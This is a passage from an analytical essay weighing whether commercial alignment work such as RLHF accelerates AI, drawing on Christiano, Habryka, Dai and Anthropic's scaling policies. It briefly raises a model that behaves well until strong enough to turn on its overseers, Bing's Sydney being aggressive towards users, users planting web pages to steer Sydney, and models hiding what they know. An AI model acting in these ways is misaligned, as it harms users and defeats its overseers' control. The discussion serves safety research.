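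Dai answered that the argument against making AI more capable has the same form. Wentworth saw a difference, because capabilities research directly builds something dangerous, and the harm depends less on other people's bad decisions. Dai replied that a theoretical advance builds nothing by itself, and that even a very capable AI does harm only if people deploy it too early or fail to secure it. People who work on capabilities can also say that good things are good, since nearly everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and highly capable.

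Dai's reply shows that people who already oppose capabilities research because of how others will use it can't reject the argument for its form alone. But Wentworth is right that the two cases can differ in degree. Because a fix removes a danger rather than adding one, as a more capable model does, it does net harm only if people's response outweighs the direct benefit. Neither side's reasoning can establish how strongly people will respond.

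### Degrees of legibility

Dai acknowledges that legibility is a spectrum but treats problems as either legible or illegible for ease of explanation. One commenter on the post objected that this simplification affects the conclusion, because if a problem becomes legible gradually, trying to solve it may be a good way to help others understand it. Another pointed out that research on a visible problem can also strengthen the case for caution, for example when defences against attacks on a model's safeguards keep failing.

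Legibility also varies between audiences. A commenter compared Dai's reasoning with a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, about choosing what to work on. The commenter took Shlegeris to be looking for problems that labs aren't working on yet but will recognise by the time they deploy AI that could transform the world. Many practical safety researchers may believe they are already working on problems executives can't see. They may also expect executives to notice these problems as AI improves. If that happens, having a solution ready is more useful than persuading executives now. Dai is more pessimistic about whether leaders will ever notice the philosophical problems.

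Problems also tend to become easier to solve as they become more legible, because researchers can test solutions on real systems. One commenter argued that the best time to work on catastrophic risks is therefore just before AI becomes dangerous, when the risks are probably easiest to see. Dai's comparison treats visible and hidden problems as equally easy to solve, so it can favour hidden problems even when researchers would achieve much more by working on visible ones.

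The same commenter considered the case that had prompted Dai to write, which was the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had felt bad about the move despite wanting more philosophers in the field. Flaws in Anthropic's model spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, are legible, but the commenter thought it extremely unlikely that a lab would slow down because of them. Without Carlsmith, the commenter argued, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and with a worse spec. On this view, the harm in Dai's argument comes only from solving problems that leaders would wait for, which may be a small share of the legible ones.

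### The assumption that leaders wait

Several commenters doubted what one called "the halt assumption", that leaders would stop if problems were visible. Another expected that competitive pressure would lead companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. A third thought that, with the right incentives, people can fail to notice even obvious problems.

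Dai replied that his argument could be limited to "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment" rather than all legible problems. The logic of this narrower argument holds, but it may apply to few problems, if any. If no safety problem would delay a release, solving one can't bring the release forward in the way Dai describes.

The assumption has two parts, and the second is much more demanding. Work on a visible problem does harm only if leaders are delaying a system because of that problem, or would later do so, and release it sooner once the problem appears solved. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it only if leaders are also willing to wait until researchers solve it, however long that takes. A company might delay a product for six months to stop it from helping with bioweapons but refuse to wait 20 years for progress in moral philosophy. In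 that case, Dai's warning about legible work could be right even if making hidden problems visible achieved much less than he hopes.

The delay must also be useful. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* points out that later isn't always safer, because computing power could accumulate in the meantime and a newly invented system could suddenly use it. One commenter on Dai's post noted that a catastrophe could begin while a company is still training or testing a system, so holding back deployment may not prevent every disaster.

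If leaders wouldn't wait for either visible or hidden problems to be fixed, the priorities would largely reverse. Fixing a visible problem would be worth doing for its direct benefits, and solving a hidden one would be worth much more than drawing attention to it.

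## The argument that commercial alignment work lowers risk

Defenders of commercial alignment work say it has indirect benefits beyond making models better behaved. Some researchers argue that people learn to solve the dangerous problems by first solving ordinary ones. Some companies, especially Anthropic, argue that selling well-behaved models gives a careful developer access to the most capable systems and influence over rivals and governments. The researchers' argument does not depend on the companies' being correct.

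### Christiano's case for RLHF research

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, and defended that work in a 2023 essay. He thinks the simplest plausible ways to align an AI system share RLHF's basic approach of training on human judgements, possibly made with help from other AI systems. He expected two serious difficulties. People might be unable to judge the consequences of a system's actions, and the system might behave well until it was strong enough to turn on them faster than anyone could correct it.

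Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought training on expensive human ratings was impractical for mundane reasons, so they took little interest in the deeper difficulties. Christiano wanted to deal with the mundane obstacles first. He considered starting with simulated ratings, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use human ratings from the start.

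Christiano's main argument is that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solutions. A warning that RLHF won't fix some speculative failure persuades few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the failure, and even fewer while models still misbehave in many ordinary ways. Building the basic solution also shows which worries were misplaced. Christiano thought much of the earlier alignment work was necessary only if RLHF needed an unaffordable number of human ratings.

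Later methods also reuse parts of RLHF. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people rate work they couldn't rate alone. Like RLHF, both require a model to learn from a judge whose time is expensive. Christiano considered both plausible ways to align mildly superhuman systems.

Christiano also argues that engineering experience carries over, even to quite different methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, often dismisses plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replies that some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants for the raters, and that people can build complex things in small steps. He adds that a field that avoided every problem whose solution made AI more useful might do no engineering at all, and would then struggle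 to put its ideas into practice.

These arguments were stronger in 2017 than they are now, because the basic solution exists and companies pay to refine it. They support only commercial alignment work that produces something later methods will need, such as a way to get correct answers on questions that raters can't check. They probably don't support work like adjusting the tone of a customer service chatbot.

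Christiano makes a similar distinction. He doesn't think RLHF research is automatically good, and he wants people to justify each project by showing that it helps with an important failure. The projects he favours include:

- preventing failures that are too rare or too costly to learn from by trial and error
- getting correct answers where people can't easily judge the results
- investigating cases where a model seems to know something that it isn't reporting
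- creating small, safe examples of the failures that could eventually be catastrophic

A bank would gladly pay for the first two. It has much less reason to pay for a demonstration of deception in a laboratory.

Christiano concedes that if training on human judgement can't work for very capable systems, RLHF was not a first step towards anything and most of its supposed benefits aren't real. He answers that nearly all the arguments for failure apply only above human level, and nobody knows how far above. He also regards it as an open question whether models would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures. His case should carry little weight for readers who are confident that the approach fails early.

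If others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano claims, the benefit of doing it early is also limited to what researchers learned in the extra time. One critic, replying to the essay, recalled defenders of RLHF arguing that the work probably wouldn't have happened without them. Both defences can be right only if the early years were valuable for research but unimportant for business. Christiano believes roughly that, and guesses that his own work brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

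### Overhang and painful taxes

Someone could accept all these research benefits and still want to withhold alignment work to slow AI down. Christiano's main reply is that withholding it creates an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up while something blocks progress and that people can exploit quickly once the block is gone.

One kind of overhang builds up when models are unhelpful and people therefore underestimate what the underlying technology can do. When somebody makes a helpful model, the public, investors and rival companies discover several years of progress at once. Christiano explains ChatGPT's impact largely in this way, and thinks the gap between what people believed and what models could do would have closed soon anyway.

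Another kind comes from money. If the largest training runs cost $1 billion when AI is close to transforming the world, a company that suddenly sees the potential can spend ten times as much on its next run. If runs already cost $10 billion, the same jump would take $100 billion, which is much harder to raise. Christiano therefore prefers the world with the more expensive runs. He wants progress to be gradual because he expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous systems and can study their failures directly. An abrupt advance would shorten that period.

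He estimates that these effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF. That estimate may be too high. The overhang is largest when inputs keep growing during the delay, but disappointing chatbots would also have discouraged investors from paying for chips and data centres, so companies would have had less computing power to catch up with later.

The premise about timing has also begun to support slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the problems that matter. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight, and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If he and Christiano are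 right about when safety research is most productive, alignment work that sped up AI in 2019 took away little useful research time, and the same speed-up now takes away much more.

Christiano also compares withholding alignment work to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He grants that this might keep taxes low, but calls it a bad way to reduce the harm taxes do. The comparison works against people who mainly want AI to cause less harm at a given level of use. It is weaker against Nielsen, who thinks the danger comes from the spread of powerful AI itself. His aim is more like keeping taxes low, which the tactic might achieve.

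### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that a major reason it exists is that safety research needs frontier models. It argued that the problems it worries about most might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. These methods include debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training according to written principles. In its view, researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need them to produce convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic added that renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because some research involves examining a model's internal workings or training it further.

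Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, then began deploying Claude once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

Anthropic largely agreed with Christiano on RLHF. It regarded RLHF as real safety research and said its own work on Constitutional AI and debate would not have been possible without it. It also argued that more honest models can help with alignment research, and that other developers have a reason to invest in alignment if it makes models more valuable. Anthropic counts this commercial value as a benefit, whereas Nielsen considers it the source of the harm. Both effects can occur together, since a rival that copies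 a profitable alignment method gets a better-behaved model and more money to build the next one.

Anthropic described a range of scenarios, including a most pessimistic one in which alignment is essentially impossible. In that case, its task would be to prove this and persuade the world to stop. It also warned that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A company would then have to raise the alarm while its products seemed to be working well, which would take unusual independence from its customers and investors.

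### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the company's case. Its central idea is a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices put pressure on the others to match them. Rivals can adopt the company's published safety techniques, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Amodei believes that a company run this way makes AI less dangerous overall than it would be without the company.

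His main example is hiring. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Anthropic (2026) gave more specific evidence in a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks that it first published in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies built filters like Anthropic's to block bioweapons requests. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and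 Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and agree that these became a foundation for regulation.

This is reasonable evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's practices, although public concern about AI was pushing every lab in the same direction. It is much weaker evidence that copying has reduced frontier risk, because a company can publish a framework without changing which models it releases. Recruits and customers can reward only the practices they notice, so the race to the top seems likely to work best on problems that Dai would call legible.

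Influence over governments has been more disappointing. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree.

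Amodei admits to a central tension in the strategy, because the race to the top works better for the leading company but being ahead also accelerates the field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He concedes many mistakes but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, but that it later released models it described as advancing the frontier.

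### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic put several of the most demanding measures in the second group.

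Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by describing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

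Anthropic's other reasons were that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade outsiders that the risks were serious, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards might have been impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged that the strictest level of security for a model's weights, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was not currently possible. Williams and Freund add that a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has an incentive not to admit that the model has crossed it.

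Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people believed. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but a later version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust.

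Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first, then came to view it more favourably. They think the collective action problem is real, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the overall risk from its models. But Williams and Freund also think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic's example can presumably have that effect if it can also lead rivals to strengthen their policies.

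The February decision suggests that the race to the top has a limit, though it doesn't refute the argument. Anthropic could sustain the safeguards it already had, and reported that their cost to the company was reasonable. It was unwilling to promise a measure that might make it lose its place at the frontier. If its rivals reason the same way, competition will spread safety practices that companies can adopt without falling behind, and the most burdensome ones will need government action. Anthropic now says much the same about the strictest measures.

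### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

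*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it in public, of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale raised over $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

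The signatories have little else in common. They include the founders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate it. Some run AI companies. A coalition this broad can't share a view on whether alignment work is harmful, and several signatories do such work themselves. Geoffrey Irving started the OpenAI team that first applied RLHF to language models, and Stephen Casper was a lead author of the survey of RLHF's limitations. The signatories object to what Anthropic does with its reputation for safety, so they challenge the company's argument from influence but barely address Christiano's argument.

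*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had raised a related objection in September. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

In his second essay, published 12 days after the statement, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. The laws would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. He still opposed a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

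Anthropic also took some steps alone. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei said this wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

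Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 is a closer comparison, and that the only safe choice is to stop the car.

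Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see these delays as a serious threat to the business. That fits equally well with Amodei's claim that caution and commercial success are compatible and with the critics' claim that Anthropic gives up little by being cautious.

### Which benefits require a frontier company

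Most of Christiano's case would hold for alignment work done anywhere. A university or government institute can test debate, study rare failures or build small examples of deception using models whose weights are public. Anthropic's point about rented access largely doesn't apply to these models, since outsiders can examine and retrain them. Christiano's arguments about overhang and taxes are reasons not to withhold alignment work, whoever does it.

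The need for access to the newest models is a better argument for working inside a frontier lab, but it is weaker than it was in 2023. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check safety practices and help assess the alignment of models and training methods. This work is narrower than open-ended research, and it depends on the company's permission. Still, the arrangement lets people study a frontier model closely without working for the company that built it, so the people most worried about safety don't have to be the ones who build it.

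Influencing rivals is much harder from outside the industry. A university can publish a safety technique, but it can't take OpenAI's recruits or customers. However, the lead that makes a company influential also speeds up the field, a drawback Amodei acknowledges. The influence outweighs this drawback only if rivals adopt practices that reduce frontier hazards by enough to make up for the lost time.

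A lead also gives a company some room to slow down. Anthropic's February policy commits it to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, provided there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

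## How much alignment work has sped up AI

Nielsen's case depends on the size of the effect as well as its direction. Almost any research benefit would outweigh the harm if RLHF brought powerful AI three days closer, but few would if it brought AI a year closer. In early 2023, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried to estimate the speed-up in the comments under Christiano's defence of RLHF.

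### The $10 billion estimate

Christiano had written that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he guessed that this had advanced AI as much as a $10 billion investment in capabilities research would have. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

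Christiano thought $10 billion was far too much. Many other things had moved AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, the surprising success of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and Google's early reluctance to scale up its own language models. If each of them got credit on this scale, he argued, the effects would add up to many times the variation there was to explain. Habryka replied with rough figures for 2023:

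- Total investment in AI was $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft.
- Investment varied by about 50% between years.
- About half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products took off.

ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8–20% of the part that depends on products. Habryka found this reasonable for the most successful AI product so far, and said even 40% wouldn't seem crazy.

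The total in this calculation is questionable. Another commenter calculated that, at $900,000 per person for salary and equipment, $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people at a single technology company, when such companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. The commenter guessed that the major companies were spending about $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies would make the total $150 billion and raise ChatGPT's share of the product-dependent part to about 27%, which is high but still within the range Habryka could believe.

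Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, he accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion, or 2–5% of the total. He also corrected his own objection about adding up effects, since independent causes add in variance rather than in size. If investment typically differs from expectations by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

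### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated the delay at 8–16 weeks.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
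|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion, on a broad definition | $10 billion |
| How much each extra dollar speeds up AGI | about the average for AI investment | 3–5 times the average |
| Whether the excitement would have come soon anyway | yes, probably with GPT-4 | much less certain |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's success | modest | at least half |
| Speed-up from releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

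Most of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates could come from how directly the money funds work on AGI. Habryka thought a good part of ChatGPT's $10 billion would go to companies trying to build AGI rather than to ordinary applications of AI. He guessed that ordinary applications do a tenth as much per dollar to bring AGI closer. Multiplying Christiano's one to four weeks by three to five gives 3–20 weeks, a range that contains Habryka's whole estimate, though Habryka said the multiplier is a guess. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race drastically, which raises his average.

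Both figures are for the release of ChatGPT, so RLHF's effect is smaller. If RLHF deserves half the credit, Habryka's estimate implies that it brought AGI four to eight weeks closer. Christiano didn't say what percentage of the credit RLHF deserves, but if it were a tenth, his estimate would imply three days at most.

Christiano separately guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, or "a few days" in total (0.3% of four years is a little more than four days). This estimate includes his part in training early language models as well as his work on RLHF. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten.

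Habryka worried even more about the number of competitors than about the lost weeks. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the existing AGI labs and expected regulation to be much harder with both racing. Another commenter replied that large companies often favour rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden breakthroughs could increase public support for regulation. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws on frontier AI, so the extra competitors didn't prevent regulation, though they may have delayed or weakened it.

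### Whether others would have developed RLHF anyway

Christiano thought people were bound to discover how good language models had become, probably when GPT-4 came out. So he preferred to ask how much spending ChatGPT had brought forward, and how much earlier that spending happened.

GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT started the race 15 weeks early. It would have brought AGI forward by less than that, because research and chip-making would have continued in the meantime. The top of Habryka's range can therefore be right only if GPT-4 would have made less of an impression without ChatGPT. That is possible, since many people first used GPT-4 through ChatGPT. OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4, so this comparison is better evidence about the timing of one product than about a world without RLHF.

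The two also disagreed about who else would have developed the method. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and that it had many of the same people. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial success. Christiano doubted it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

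The other major labs adopted RLHF, so it was evidently practical to copy once ChatGPT had shown its value, but this doesn't show how long they would have taken without that demonstration. Habryka recalled, though he wasn't sure, that Christiano had argued before ChatGPT that if RLHF were such a bottleneck, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. If Habryka remembered correctly, ChatGPT is a good example of the market overlooking something valuable.

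Christiano conceded that the early start on RLHF was worth less than he had hoped. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger, so researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF. He also conceded that safety researchers' help in training language models at all was a better argument that they had done harm than their work on RLHF.

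### Bing's Sydney

Soon after this exchange began, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which became known as Sydney, was aggressive towards users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF. Habryka saw this as a natural experiment comparing RLHF with what appeared to be the next best method. He considered Sydney commercially unviable, while ChatGPT had caused much less embarrassment despite months of deliberate abuse. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

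One commenter agreed with Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, and that careful training on good examples could have worked much better. Sydney often repeated itself, a fault the commenter didn't see in Google's LaMDA or OpenAI's text-davinci-002, neither of which used RLHF. Habryka found poor training data a plausible explanation, but he was sceptical and suggested a bet. Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting pages there to steer its behaviour.

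OpenAI's own models allow a cleaner comparison, because it tuned text-davinci-002 on good examples and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. Gwern objected that average scores on tame questions are a poor measure of how a model performs with hostile users, which may matter more to a large company worried about its reputation. A commenter similarly suspected that RLHF helps models modestly in giving good answers and considerably more in avoiding terrible ones.

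Sydney therefore supports part of Habryka's case. A chatbot's worst answers can hurt a product even when the underlying model is impressive, so Christiano's evidence about average quality isn't enough to determine RLHF's commercial value. But Sydney doesn't show that RLHF was necessary, because the account of how Microsoft trained it was a guess, and careful training on good examples might have worked. One badly behaved chatbot is also too little evidence for an estimate as specific as half of ChatGPT's impact.

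### Whether buyers pay for safety

In 2023, both sides assumed that better-behaved models make more money, but disagreed about how much. A 2026 LessWrong post disputes that assumption, arguing that the labs that put speed first captured the market, users revolted against preachy models, and safety advocates failed to persuade businesses to pay extra. According to the post, safety then became a measurable cost, while nobody could yet prove the risks it was meant to prevent. If that were true of all commercial alignment work, the work would slow companies down and couldn't accelerate AI through sales.

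The post gives no sales figures for this claim, and one reader complained that it uses "safety" to mean several different things. Someone who dislikes being lectured by a chatbot may still pay for one that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts. The post also concedes that the commercial case was weaker before AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. It proposes making safety part of the certification of business systems, service contracts and liability for failures, so that companies would have a lasting reason to pay for it.

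Product announcements suggest that customers want some kinds of safety more than others. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (Anthropic, 2026) advertised a lower rate of undesirable behaviour than the previous version and said the model was generally safer as an agent. Anthropic presumably thought this would appeal to buyers, though the announcement focused more on coding, tool use and price. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) said that Fable 5.1 took steps to address customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved users, and its safeguards are designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Some customers evidently find the standard safeguards too restrictive.

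This is weak evidence, because companies choose what to put in their announcements. Anthropic's commercial success isn't conclusive either, since the company also sells some of the most capable models. But the announcements fit the earlier examples of InstructGPT, which raters preferred because it followed instructions, and DALL·E 2, which saw less adoption than rivals with looser limits. Buyers seem willing to pay for reliability but reluctant to accept restrictions. It is therefore plausible that alignment work on reliability accelerates AI, but much less plausible that work on safeguards customers don't want does so.

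### What has driven progress since 2023

Labs have recently published data that help show where their progress comes from. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text before any further training, and lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage that follows. RLHF could therefore lower it only indirectly, for instance by earning money for research.

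*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI, and proposed them as a basis for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Much of OpenAI's recent progress has therefore come in pretraining, before RLHF. However, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text, and that differences in how models divide text into units can affect the scores.

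According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A Chinese press account of Kaplan's paper, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a noticeably better loss than o3 but scored only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

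The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. In a separate analysis, it found that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up around that time. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

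RLHF and reasoning training both use reinforcement learning, but RLHF rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, whereas reasoning training mostly rewards solving problems whose answers can be checked. The shared method is therefore not a reason to credit all of these gains to alignment work. Kaplan describes a single stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the index scores don't separate the effects of the two kinds of teaching. The slower progress on the restricted coding test suggests that models mostly improve at the skills labs train for. If so, alignment's direct share of the gains is probably small, but this is an inference.

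RLHF may still have helped the development of reasoning models. OpenAI's alignment team had to build substantial infrastructure for training language models before it finished its first RLHF project on them in 2019, and later teams may have reused some of those tools and skills. But o1 didn't appear until five years later, so others had plenty of time to develop the same tools.

Labs can also switch between ways of making progress. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning. Similarly, if RLHF had been withheld in 2019, companies would probably have put more into training on good examples or made the underlying models larger.

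### Explanations for the recent speed-up

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a simple explanation for OpenAI's faster pretraining. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and then ordinary research from that whole period produced results all at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. On this reading, a rapid catch-up followed the delay, much as Christiano's overhang argument predicts. But this isn't a close test of the argument, because investors kept paying for chips during the delay.

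Different labs also sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The author suggests that both changes could have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. If so, a new commercial or technical success in alignment is less likely to have caused Anthropic's speed-up.

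Faster progress in pretraining doesn't always make products more capable to the same degree. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis put the acceleration in OpenAI's loss at between 4 and 10 times, but the Epoch index showed no comparable jump. Customers buy finished models, and a better base model earns little until further training makes it useful. Alignment work and pretraining are therefore partly complements, so assigning each a fixed percentage of the credit can be misleading.

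### How extra money turns into progress

Christiano and Habryka both converted investment into time. This has become harder because a lab's progress now depends less on the size of its largest training run. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that improved algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of them.

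Better data has also contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. These were small experiments, and the results may differ for frontier models.

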